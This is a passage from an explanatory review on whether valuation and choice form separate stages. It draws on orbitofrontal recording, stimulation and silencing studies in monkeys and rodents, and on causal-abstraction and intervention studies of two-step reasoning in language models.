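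| Option 1 | Option 2 | Changed from first row | Both systems intact | A damaged | B damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 5) | (4, 4) | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| (2, 5) | (4, 4) | Amount of option 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| (6, 1) | (4, 4) | Probability of option 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
| (6, 5) | (8, 4) | Amount of option 2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| (6, 5) | (4, 8) | Probability of option 2 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Both intact systems switch to option 2 after any of the four changes. After damage, system A no longer responds to anything about option 1 but still evaluates option 2 normally, while system B no longer responds to the amount in either option but still compares their probabilities.

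The researcher doesn't need to damage exactly one unit. Everything after A's middle layer depends on option 1 only through w₁a₁ + w₂p₁, so damaging that layer can't change how A weighs amount against probability within an option. Everything after B's middle layer depends on the two amounts only through their difference, so damaging that layer can't make B more sensitive to one option's amount than to the other's. Neither conclusion holds if later steps also use the raw attributes.

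### Independence given value

Some tests require no damage. If the offer affects choice only through a value signal, then among trials with the same value signal, the offer should say nothing more about the choice. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Each of the three basic causal graphs for value and choice implies a different one:

| Causal graph | What should be independent |
|---|---|
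| offer → value signal → choice | Offer and choice, given the value signal |
| value signal ← offer → choice | Value signal and choice, given the offer |
| offer → choice → value signal | Offer and value signal, given the choice |

If the offer still predicts the choice among trials with the same value signal, it may affect the choice by a route that bypasses that signal. But an unmeasured variable that affects both the signal and the choice can produce the same result. Suppose arousal raises the value signal and separately makes the animal more likely to accept an offer. Among trials with the same value signal, those with poorer offers will tend to have higher arousal, so the offer will predict the choice even if it affects the choice only through the value signal.

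Measurement noise is a more common problem. Suppose an offer of size s produces a value signal v = s + u, where u is random variation inside the brain, and the choice margin depends only on v. The researcher records m = v + e, where e is measurement noise. The best linear prediction of v from the offer and the recording is

(1 − λ)s + λm, where λ = var(u) / [var(u) + var(e)]

With a perfect recording, λ is 1 and the offer correctly shows no separate effect. If the measurement noise is as large as the internal variation, λ is 0.5, and half the offer's effect seems to bypass the value signal. Running more trials only makes this misleading estimate more precise, but recording more neurons can reduce the measurement noise e.

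If the experimenter had randomised the offers, a successful test would count against the other two graphs. It would not rule out System B, because a researcher could decode V₁ and V₂ from the inputs that B carries forward and find that B's choice is independent of the offers given those two numbers.

Weichwald and colleagues turned this kind of reasoning into rules for interpreting recordings. For each recorded feature, such as the activity of one brain area, the researcher checks whether it is related to the experimental condition by itself, and whether it improves a decoder that already has all the other features:

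| Related by itself | Improves the decoder | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | An effect of the stimulus | Inconclusive |
| Yes | No | Only an indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| No | No | Neither | Neither |

A feature that "provides context" helps the decoder subtract noise, like the heartbeat channel in the earlier example. "Direct" and "indirect" are relative to the features the researcher recorded. The rules also assume that the researcher can detect every dependence and that no two causal effects cancel each other out.

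Weichwald and colleagues applied the rules to the brain waves of 18 men who were told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The instruction appeared to affect rhythms over the sensorimotor or visual cortex directly, but to affect rhythms in higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only through other brain activity.

The right-hand column is less helpful for claims about stages. As in the earlier example, a value signal that affects choice only through a comparison adds nothing to a decoder that already has the comparison signal. By the rules, the value signal is then not a direct cause of choice, as the stage account predicts. But the value signal would also add nothing if the comparison came first and fed back to the value area. Weichwald and colleagues make this point about a claim that the amygdala improves memory by acting on the hippocampus. The predicted independence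 would also hold if the hippocampus drove both the amygdala and memory.

### Direct and indirect effects

Mediation analysis measures how much of one variable's effect passes through another. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the input is x and a researcher sets the mediator to m, and let M(x) be the mediator's normal value for input x. When the input changes from x to x′,

total effect = Y(x′, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))  
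indirect effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x, M(x))  
direct effect = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x))

To measure the indirect effect, researchers change only the mediator, giving it the value it would have if the input had changed. To measure the direct effect, they change the input but hold the mediator at its original value.

Suppose option 1 improves from (6, 1) to (6, 5) while option 2 stays at (4, 4). The margin rises from −1 to 3, a total effect of 4. In System A, with V₁ as the mediator, the indirect effect is 4 and the direct effect is 0. In System B, with the amount difference as the mediator, the indirect effect is 0 and the direct effect is 4, because the change was in probability. If the amount had improved instead, the effect would have been entirely indirect in both systems. Showing that a system has a value stage therefore requires testing more than one attribute of an option and finding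 that they affect choice through the same mediator.

In a neural network, a researcher can measure the direct and indirect effects by patching the mediator. In brains, researchers usually have to estimate them from recordings, and noise in the mediator makes the direct effect look too large, as in the calculation above. The two effects also may not add up to the total effect. If the output is x × m and the mediator m equals x, raising x from 1 to 2 has a total effect of 3, but the direct and indirect effects are each 1.

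### Changing one step at a time

The psychologist Sternberg (1999) proposed dividing a mental process into parts that can be modified separately. As evidence, he looked for one manipulation that changes part A but not part B, and another that changes B but not A. Ideally, the researcher also has a pure measure of each part, one that the other part doesn't affect.

Choices depend on both valuation and comparison, so a change in choices alone may not show which of the two changed. Suppose a monkey chooses by the softmax rule with β = 1, and the options are worth 3 and 2. It picks the better one 73% of the time. Doubling both values raises this to 88%, and so does doubling β, which makes the comparison more reliable. If hunger doubled the values and rest doubled β, both would change the monkey's choices in the same way. A recording of the value signal could distinguish the effect of hunger from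 that of rest, because the signal should grow with hunger and stay the same with rest.

*Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001) also considers measures that reflect several parts at once, such as response time. If valuation has to finish before comparison starts, and hunger adds 40 ms to valuation while fatigue adds 60 ms to comparison, then hunger and fatigue together should add 100 ms to the response time. This prediction relies on the assumption that the durations of the two stages are summed.

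*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (2011), a comment on Sternberg's later work, points out that experimenters usually need to reason in the other direction, from a pattern in the data to the number of modules. Nonlinearity, the "curse" in the comment's subtitle, can make this inference go wrong. For example, a value area firing close to its maximum will barely respond to a further rise in value, so a manipulation that affects both steps could seem to affect only the comparison.

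### Matching a network to an algorithm

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more systematic approach in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). The researcher proposes an algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and writes it as a causal model, with an equation that computes each variable from others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If the algorithm describes the network, intervening on a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as intervening on the corresponding activations.

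The main tool is the interchange intervention. The researcher runs the algorithm on one input but gives an intermediate variable the value it would have for a second input. The researcher then runs the network on the first input, replaces the corresponding activations with those from the second, and checks whether the network's output agrees with the algorithm's. The share of cases that agree is the interchange intervention accuracy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gives the right output for every ordinary input but fails this test, so its internal steps do not fit the algorithm, at least under the proposed matching of variables to activations.

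The two trials from the earlier example can be used to test Systems A and B. The first offers (6, 5) against (8, 2), and the second offers (2, 4) against (4, 1). If the algorithm values each option and then compares the values, replacing V₁ in the first trial with V₁ from the second gives 6 against 10, and the choice switches to option 2. Patching A's middle layer produces this switch. B's middle layer is the same in both trials, so patching it from one to the other changes nothing, and B still chooses option 1.

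The result depends on where the researcher patches. If the researcher patches B's inputs, replacing the component along the decoder's direction for V₁ sets w₁a₁ + w₂p₁ to its value in the second trial. B's choice then changes as the algorithm predicts, so B would score 100% on interchanges of V₁ at that site.

Variables rarely line up with single units in real networks. Distributed alignment search, introduced in 2023, therefore learns a rotation of the activations that places each of the algorithm's variables along its own axes. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the theory and includes interchange interventions in sequence, where the result of one determines the value used in the next. Such sequences are useful for algorithms with more than two steps.

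### Two-step questions in language models

Two-step factual questions are a good test because the researcher knows what the intermediate answer should be. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. It could also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Both routes lead to Austin, but replacing the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California should change the answer to Sacramento only if the model uses the two-step route.

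Early studies found better evidence that language models recall an intermediate fact than that they use it. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". It tested whether the model internally recalled Stevie Wonder (the first step), and whether strengthening this recall helped it use stored information about his mother (the second). For some types of question, more than 80% of prompts showed signs of both steps. On average, however, the evidence was substantial only for the first step, and only the evidence for that step became stronger in larger models.

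*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) found that models identified the intermediate answer in early layers and began the second step only afterwards. By then, the remaining layers might not contain the fact needed for that step. This would explain why a model can recall each fact separately but fail to combine them.

Correct answers alone are weak evidence that a model reached them in two steps. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that the answer may have often appeared in the training data next to the question's subject or relation. It recommends excluding questions that a model could answer from such an association.

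In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied the Dallas question in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found an internal representation of Texas, and when they substituted California for it, the model answered Sacramento. Another Anthropic study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), tested 50 two-step questions using the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word, the J-lens finds a direction that, averaged over many texts, makes the model more likely to say that word now or later. When the researchers swapped the direction for the unspoken intermediate answer with the direction for an alternative, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the predicted new answer in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

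Such a swap could work without a second step if the intermediate's direction already contained the answer. For example, when the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, but the direction for "ant" might partly encode "6". The researchers therefore also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediates took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that later layers still had to compute the answer.

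They also tested the same swap with different second steps. Replacing France with China changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. A single direction seems unlikely to encode all these answers at once. But the method was less reliable across a wider range of concepts, succeeding in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. It failed mostly where the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, so many of the failures may come from a poor choice of direction rather than the lack of an intermediate step.

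*MicroLens* looked more closely at where Gemma-3-4B uses the intermediate. Its swap removes the old word's component and adds the new word's direction in proportion:

h′ = h − (h·d_old)d_old + s|h·d_old|d_new

Here d_old and d_new are the two words' directions, and s is the strength of the swap, which was 4 for these questions. The researchers tested 40 pairs of questions about US states and 40 about countries, all of which the model normally answered correctly:

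| Edit | New capital, US (%) | New capital, world (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's token | 92 | 98 |
| Swap the city itself | 65 | 85 |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | At most 8 | At most 22 |

"Texas" was readable at both "Dallas" and the last token, but the model seems to have computed the capital mainly from the copy at "Dallas". Swapping Texas for California at the last token made the model name the state instead of its capital. From layer 25 onwards, copying the last token's whole activation vector from a question about Oakland did change the answer, but by then the vector may already have contained information about the capital.

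Decoding and intervention can support different conclusions, as they do for the world questions. In 77% of these questions, the capital became readable at the last token no later than the country did, which would be consistent with a memorised link from city to capital. Yet swapping the country at the city's token redirected the answer 98% of the time. The model may have both a direct route and one through the country, or the lens may detect the capital more easily than the country.

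There is also some evidence that the two steps can fail separately. Gemma answered 25 of 46 US questions and 30 of 51 world questions correctly. In most of its errors it stopped halfway, such as answering "Florida" for Tampa, so the first step worked and the second did not. The swaps change the result of the first step while the second still works. This comes close to Sternberg's criterion, although the halfway errors occurred naturally rather than from changing the second step.

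*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) covers more questions, but its test is less specific than a swap. Its automated method found a group of features for the intermediate in 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals. Suppressing these features made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, even on questions the model had got wrong. However, suppression could lower the correct answer's probability through general damage, whereas a swap has to produce one particular new answer.

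### When models do not work in order

Questions with more steps fit the step-by-step account less well. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with two to four steps. They inserted activations from a question into a separate prompt and checked which entities the model then described. In two-step questions, the intermediate entity became decodable before the answer. In four-step questions on Llama 3, the final answer was decodable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was decodable at the subject's token from layer 5.6.

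Liu and colleagues conclude that models recall many related facts in parallel and then select among them. When they disrupted the early activations at the last few tokens, GPT-J often stopped giving the correct answer, so it seems to rely partly on this early recall. The effect was much weaker in Llama 3, which was more sensitive to disruption at the subject's token. An early trace of the answer may also be a guess based on the end of the question. For example, a question that ends by asking for a country's capital already narrows down the possible answers. Such a guess doesn't rule out a slower computation through the intermediates.

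Models can also fail to learn the second step. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built an artificial corpus and tested two-step questions whose intermediate had never appeared in a two-step training example. A standard transformer answered almost none of them. They then built networks that run the same layers twice and pass the intermediate into the second run as if it were an input word. Two of the three versions were almost perfect when trained only to predict the answers. When trained to predict every word, as language models normally are, these networks improved and then got worse, although they could still recall both facts.

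*Physics of Language Models* (2026) instead put the facts in the prompt, which gave three people's birth years and said that three others were each born in the same year as one of them. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did not reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy expected from guessing. The success with Dallas therefore can't be assumed for other questions or models, and researchers need to test the particular intermediate they are interested in.

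### Can any algorithm match any network?

The most serious objection to causal abstraction comes from Sutter and colleagues, who proved that a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network that solves a task to almost any algorithm for it. Their main assumption is that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input. The mapping can then identify the inputs that produced the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the interchange, and set the activations so that the network produces that output. The mapping itself computes the algorithm, much as a flexible decoder can compute XOR.

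Their perfect score on untrained language models suggests that this can happen in practice. Even after full training, the two smallest Pythia models couldn't identify which of two people received something. Yet a nonlinear mapping also matched these models to an algorithm for the task, though less accurately.

Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the mapping from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. This limitation is only partly reassuring, because in their experiments the mappings for untrained models still succeeded on held-out examples. Testing on new kinds of sentences would be stricter.

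A stronger reply is to restrict the mapping. In the largest Pythia model tested, which has 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only after training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Comparing trained and untrained networks under the same linear mapping is therefore a useful control. But a linear mapping, like a linear decoder, can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly.

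Researchers can also choose the directions without fitting them to the task. The J-lens directions come from averages over general text, so they can't have been fitted to the answers to two-step questions. If swapping Texas for California along these directions produces Sacramento, the link between California and its capital must come from the model. Sutter and colleagues' objection is much weaker against this kind of result than against a mapping trained to make the interchange succeed.

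If option value is a weighted sum of the attributes, a linear mapping is still too permissive, which is why System B passes the interchange test at its inputs. A task in which value is the product of amount and probability gives a stricter test. Suppose one option is (2, 8), worth 16, and another is (6, 6), worth 36. Patching the second option's attribute sum into the first, by adding 1 to each attribute, gives (3, 9), worth 27 instead of 36. No single direction in the raw attributes works for every pair of options, so a direction that does work is better evidence that the system has combined them. But a system that holds the logarithms of amount and probability could still pass by adding them, so the researcher also has to test whether the site carries those logarithms separately.

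## Worked case: option value and choice in the orbitofrontal cortex

The best-known evidence for a valuation stage comes from monkeys choosing between juices. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices at a time in varying amounts. Coloured squares on a screen showed the type of juice and the number of drops, and the monkey chose by moving its eyes to one side. If a monkey picks one drop of juice A as often as three drops of juice B, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to that monkey. The researchers can then express every value in drops of B:

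| Offer | Value of A | Value of B | Likely choice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 drop of A or 2 of B | 3 | 2 | A | 3 |
| 1 drop of A or 6 of B | 3 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2 drops of A or 5 of B | 6 | 5 | A | 6 |

Of 931 neurons recorded in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), 505 (54%) responded differently to different offers. Fewer than 5% responded to the position of the juices or the direction of the eye movement. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reports that three variables explained the responses better than alternatives such as total value or the difference in value. Some cells tracked the offer value of one juice, some tracked the chosen value, and some signalled which juice the monkey chose.

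The three groups are similar in size. In *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022) analysed 183 offer value cells (35% of the three groups' total), 174 chosen value cells (34%) and 160 chosen juice cells (31%).

These variables look like the inputs and outputs of a decision. The comparison uses the value of each offer and results in a chosen juice with a certain value. Shi and colleagues therefore propose that offer value cells provide the main input to a circuit in the same area, where chosen juice cells and chosen value cells carry out the comparison.

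### What offer value cells track

The researchers related the firing of single neurons to one variable at a time, so no decoder could have done the computing. Slow drift is also less of a worry than it was for action values in the striatum, because the amounts on offer change at random from trial to trial. But monkeys tend to pick the same juice again, so drift could still make some neurons wrongly appear to be chosen juice cells.

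A harder problem is that, within a session, the offer value of juice A is the number of drops of A multiplied by a constant, so a cell that encoded only the number of drops would look exactly like an offer value cell. Chosen value cells are more convincing. In the last two rows of the table, the monkey takes either six drops of B or two drops of A, and a chosen value cell responds equally to both, so its activity must reflect how much the monkey likes each juice.

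But a chosen value exists only after a choice, so these cells could be signalling the expected result of a decision made elsewhere. *Neuronal activity in the gustatory cortex during economic choice* shows that this is a real possibility. It reports that neurons in this taste-processing area tracked the chosen value soon after the offers appeared but did not systematically represent the value of each offer.

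Padoa-Schioppa and Cai review later experiments in which OFC neurons reflected how monkeys traded the amount of juice against delay or physical effort. *Neuronal activity in dorsal anterior cingulate cortex during economic choices* likewise reports that offer value signals in the OFC combined the juice with the cost of the action needed to get it.

Satiety provides another test, because it changes what a drink is worth without changing the number of drops. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, let monkeys choose between options that each contained two different rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, they lost interest in some rewards faster than others. Responses in the OFC changed accordingly, which would not have happened if the cells encoded only the number of drops.

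Offer value cells also seem to encode the value of each juice separately. *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007) found that a cell's response to one juice did not depend on which other juice was available. This counts against the idea that the OFC represents only differences between options, as System B's middle layer does. It doesn't exclude a version of System B that carries its inputs forward, because a cell that passed on the amount of apple juice would also respond the same way whichever other juice was available.

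Neurons do encode value differences in some tasks. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019), monkeys saw two pictures in sequence, and many neurons encoded the difference in value once the second picture appeared. The same area may therefore hold both the values and the result of comparing them.

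### Alternating between the options

In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex*, Rich and Wallis (2016) aimed to follow decisions on single trials. They taught monkeys to associate pictures with four levels of reward, then let them choose between two pictures.

Wallis notes in a review that decisions are difficult to decode because researchers have no independent record of what the subject is thinking, so they don't know what to train the decoder on. Rich and Wallis avoided this by training a linear decoder on trials with only one picture. When they applied it to choices, its output alternated between the value of the picture the monkey would choose and the value of the other one. The pattern of alternation predicted whether the monkey would decide quickly or hesitate.

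This suggests that the OFC evaluates one option at a time, which System A could do but System B could not. But each picture stood for a single level of reward, so the monkeys had no separate attributes to combine, and computing a picture's value meant only remembering what it was worth.

The decoder may also exaggerate the alternation. Its probabilities for the four levels must add up to 100%, so when one rises, the others together must fall. If the neurons held a steady mixture of two values, noise could make the decoder favour first one and then the other. The link with decision speed is evidence against this explanation, especially if it holds when the same two pictures are shown repeatedly.

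The alternation may depend on where the monkey is looking. In *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex* (Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues, 2024), two monkeys saw one gamble after the other, on opposite sides of a screen. Each gamble appeared for 400 ms, followed by a blank screen for 600 ms. During the blank periods, the monkeys often looked at where the gambles had been. Activity in 248 OFC neurons reflected the value of the gamble that had appeared where the monkey was looking, even if the other gamble had appeared more recently. The longer a monkey looked at an empty location, the more likely it was to choose the gamble that had been there.

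After Ferro and colleagues accounted for the values of the gambles, the remaining variation in neural activity still predicted choices. They conclude that the monkeys were evaluating the gambles again from memory. However, they analysed value as the product of amount and probability, and the activity of a neuron that responds to only one of these will also correlate with the product. If amount and probability vary independently and evenly between 0 and 1, the correlation between amount and the product is 0.65.

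Balewski's *Prefrontal and Subcortical Dynamics of Value-Based Decision Making* reports that the alternation predicted choices, but that the option the monkey would choose did not become dominant as the decision approached. One might expect it to become dominant if the comparison took place in the OFC. Balewski suggests that a later area, such as the anterior cingulate cortex or the caudate nucleus (part of the striatum), adds up the alternating signals until it reaches a decision.

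*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) suggests another purpose for the alternation. It describes an artificial network trained to choose which option to evaluate next. On a version of Rich and Wallis's task, the network reproduced the alternation they had found in monkeys. A network can therefore learn to alternate because evaluation uses limited resources and it has to choose what to evaluate. This is compatible with a valuation stage, but it makes it harder to treat valuation and choice as two steps that each happen once, because the state of the decision so far influences what the network evaluates next.

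### Separate dimensions for value and choice

Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020), in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, offered two monkeys between zero and eight drops of juice on each trial. A monkey accepted the offer by keeping its eyes on a point for several seconds, which takes effort, or rejected it by looking away. The monkeys usually accepted large offers and rejected small ones, but they made enough exceptions to separate offer size from choice.

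The researchers recorded from 410 units (single neurons or small groups) and used regression to measure how strongly each one responded to three variables: the offer size, the choice, and the expected reward, which is the offer size if the monkey accepts and zero if it doesn't. The coefficients for one variable across all the units define a direction in the population's activity. These directions were at most modestly correlated with one another, so a later brain area could recover each variable with a different weighted sum of the units' activity. Activity along the offer direction distinguished offer sizes soon after the offers appeared, faded by 1.5 seconds, and did not depend on whether the monkey accepted.

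It is tempting to treat each direction as a separate step. But suppose two neurons combine a value v and a choice c:

x₁ = v + c  
x₂ = v − c

Adding the two gives 2v and subtracting them gives 2c, so value and choice lie along perpendicular directions. They would do so whether the value caused the choice, the offer caused both separately, or both signals came from another part of the brain. Separate directions are useful for a system with separate steps, because they allow one signal to change without disturbing the other. To show that the steps are separate, a researcher would have to push activity along one direction and measure the effect on activity along the other.

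The order of the signals is also less informative than it looks. Kimmel and colleagues calculated the offer direction from the first half-second after the offer, and the directions for choice and expected reward from the period after that. They chose these windows because they expected the monkeys to need the variables at those times. Their conclusions held for a range of windows, but they did not design the method to discover which variable came first.

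Kimmel and colleagues also found no sign of three distinct groups of cells for offer value, chosen value and the chosen option. Single units often responded to several variables, at about the rate expected if each variable were assigned to units at random. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* used a clustering method and concluded that the cells do fall into these groups. The tasks may explain the disagreement, since Kimmel and colleagues' monkeys accepted or rejected one offer instead of choosing between two juices.

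Distinct groups of cells would make it easier to describe a circuit in which one kind of cell feeds another. But a mixed population could perform the same computation, so the existence of a valuation stage doesn't depend on whether the cells form distinct groups.

### Stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex in monkeys

Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices*, tested whether changing activity in the OFC changes choices. Monkeys saw two offers of juice in sequence, and the researchers passed a current through the OFC during either the first or the second offer.

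Cells for different juices lie close together, so a current is likely to excite all of them. One might expect the effects to cancel out. They don't, because offer value cells adjust to the range of values in a session, as *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* explains. If a cell uses the same range of firing rates R whatever the range of values,

firing rate = baseline + R × value / range of values

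so s extra spikes per second are equivalent to an increase in value of

s × range of values / R

Suppose R is 20 spikes per second, and that the values of juice A run from 0 to 6 and those of juice B from 0 to 12. Two extra spikes per second then add 0.6 to the value of A and 1.2 to the value of B, so the monkey should choose B more often. Stimulation did bias choices in a way that depended on the ranges. This is good evidence that later processing uses these signals, because general arousal or an eye twitch would not be expected to produce such a bias.

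Stimulation tests whether activity in the OFC is sufficient to bias choices, so the result doesn't support WashU Medicine's announcement that the values computed there are a necessary part of making a choice. It also doesn't show that the cells encode complete values, because in this task, cells that tracked the number of drops of one juice and adapted to the range of amounts would produce the same bias.

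At 125 microamps (µA), the highest current, stimulation during the second offer also made choices more variable. The stimulation might have disrupted the comparison, which can begin only when the second offer appears, but such a strong current can also affect fibres that connect other areas. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) therefore repeated the experiment with only 5 to 15 µA in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*. They stimulated during the first offer in 49 sessions and during the second in 42, always on a random half of the trials in which the monkey had a free choice.

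They fitted the choices with a curve that separates bias from variability:

Pr(choose B) = Φ(a₀ + η log(drops of B / drops of A) + order bias)

Here Φ converts a score into a probability between 0 and 1, and η is the steepness of the curve. Suppose that order has no effect and that a monkey is indifferent when offered three drops of B for each drop of A. If the ratio of B to A rises to 4.5, the monkey chooses B 95% of the time when η is 4, but 89% of the time when η is 3. In both cases it is indifferent at a ratio of 3.

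Weak stimulation during the second offer reduced η without changing the relative value of the juices or the order bias. Stimulation during the first offer did not affect η. The monkeys did not make more errors, respond more slowly, or fall back on habits such as always choosing one side. Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the current disrupted the comparison but left the values intact.

This would be strong evidence for two separate steps if noise could not also explain it. Stimulation during the second offer might make the value signals noisier without shifting their average. The same noise during the first offer could disrupt the choice less if the monkey has time to recover before comparing the offers.

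The effects also do not increase steadily with the current:

| Current | Biases in value or order | More variable choices |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15 µA | No clear change | Yes, during the second offer |
| 25 and 50 µA | Yes | No |
| 125 µA | Yes | Yes, during the second offer |

Oddly, a weak current and a strong one both disrupt the comparison, but a moderate one does not. The currents may affect different sets of neurons, but the data came from separate experiments, so comparing all the currents in the same monkeys would make the result more convincing.

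### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex in rodents

If choices depend on values in the OFC, silencing the OFC should impair choices. In *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), Gardner, Conroy and colleagues trained six rats to choose between food pellets of different flavours, such as banana and bacon. Symbols on two touchscreens showed the flavour and number of pellets. On half of the trials in each test session, the researchers used light to silence the medial OFC while the rat considered the offers.

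Silencing had almost no effect on the rats' choices. Without it, they were indifferent between one pellet of their preferred flavour and 1.65 pellets of the other. Silencing changed this ratio by only 0.3%, whereas a change of about 10% would have been statistically significant. If the area had assigned value to the flavours while other areas handled the number of pellets, silencing it should have moved the ratio towards 1. Silencing also did not make choices more variable.

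The silencing seems to have worked, because silencing the same area in the same rats disrupted a task in which they had to work harder and harder for each reward. It had no effect on choices even early in each session, which makes it less likely that the rats gradually learned to compensate. The group had earlier silenced the lateral OFC during the same choice task and also found no effect on choices. They suggest that several overlapping circuits can support this kind of choice.

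By contrast, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, found that silencing the lateral orbital area severely disrupted choices between juices. The mice fell back on simpler habits, such as licking on the same side or choosing the same juice as last time. This shows that the area matters for choice, but not whether it computes values, compares them, or does both.

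Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, looked for a more specific effect. Their rats chose between blackcurrant and lemon water. The pattern on a screen showed the flavour, and its size usually showed the amount. The researchers silenced several areas while the rats were looking at the patterns:

| What they silenced | Choices follow amount less closely | Flavour preferences change |
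|---|---|---|
| Ventrolateral OFC | Yes | Yes |
| Dorsomedial striatum | Yes | No |
| Connection from the OFC to the dorsomedial striatum | Yes | No |
| Prelimbic cortex | No | No |
| Mediodorsal thalamus | No | No |

When only one flavour was available, the rats responded faster for larger rewards even with the OFC or the striatum silenced. They could therefore still see the patterns and remember what each one meant.

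Gore and colleagues conclude that silencing the connection disrupted decisions based on amount but left flavour preferences intact. This might seem to mean that the connection carries only the amount. A simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose a rat's tendency to choose blackcurrant depends on

β × (w × extra drops of blackcurrant + f)

where w is the weight on amount, f is the rat's liking for blackcurrant over lemon, measured in the same units, and β is the reliability of the comparison. The rat is indifferent when lemon has f/w more drops. If w and f are both 1, that is one drop. Halving w, which affects only amount, raises it to two drops. Halving β makes the choices less consistent but leaves the point of indifference at one drop, which is closer to what Gore and colleagues observed.

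Their results therefore fit the idea that the OFC sends the striatum a signal that already combines flavour and amount. But most rats had only modest preferences between the flavours, so a shift in the point of indifference could have been hard to detect. That point is also harder to estimate when choices become erratic, which could explain some of the apparent change in preferences after the OFC was silenced.

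The researchers also used a linear decoder to compare when activity in each area predicted which side the rat would choose. With the same number of units from each area, accuracy peaked in the OFC before the striatum. The OFC led by an average of 24 ± 23 ms on trials where the rat chose the larger reward, but the striatum led by 45 ± 27 ms on the other trials. The difference between the two kinds of trial was significant, so it is more reliable than either lead alone. Silencing the connection provides better evidence than timing does that the striatum uses information from the OFC.

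### Why the results differ

The rodent experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. The researchers silenced different parts of the OFC and used different light-sensitive proteins to do it. Gardner and colleagues' rats also had weeks of practice with the same symbols, and each session used only 11 combinations of flavours and amounts. The rats could have learned what to do for each combination, and so no longer needed to work out its value.

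Rodents and monkeys may also use the OFC differently. In Gore and colleagues' rats, OFC neurons mainly represented the reward on the left, the reward on the right and the side chosen, but the activity of neurons in the monkey OFC depends little on position. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai note that separate groups of neurons in the rodent OFC encode the amount of food and the delay before it arrives, whereas neurons in the monkey OFC combine such attributes. They suggest that the rodent OFC may not correspond closely to the monkey OFC, but that differences between the tasks could also explain the discrepancy.

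Evidence from people is closer to the monkey results but less precise. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe a study in which patients with OFC damage were more likely than others to have circular preferences among foods. They argue that the damage disrupted the ability to compute or compare values. But noisier choices would be enough to produce circular preferences. Someone who chose at random would have them in a quarter of all sets of three foods, on average.

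### Tracing biases to valuation or comparison

Shi and colleagues tried to find out which step causes particular mistakes. Over 241 sessions, two monkeys chose between juices offered either side by side or in sequence. When the offers came in sequence, the monkeys chose less consistently and were biased towards the second offer and towards the juice they generally preferred.

Behaviour alone can't explain why a monkey favours the second offer. It might value any juice more when it comes second, or it might value both offers correctly and compare them unfairly. Shi and colleagues used the three groups of cells to look for the source of each effect:

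| Effect of showing the offers in sequence | Where it appeared in neural activity |
|---|---|
| Less consistent choices | Weaker signals in offer value cells |
| Bias towards the second offer | During the comparison, with no effect on offer value cells |
| Extra bias towards the preferred juice | Late in the trial, shortly before the eye movement |

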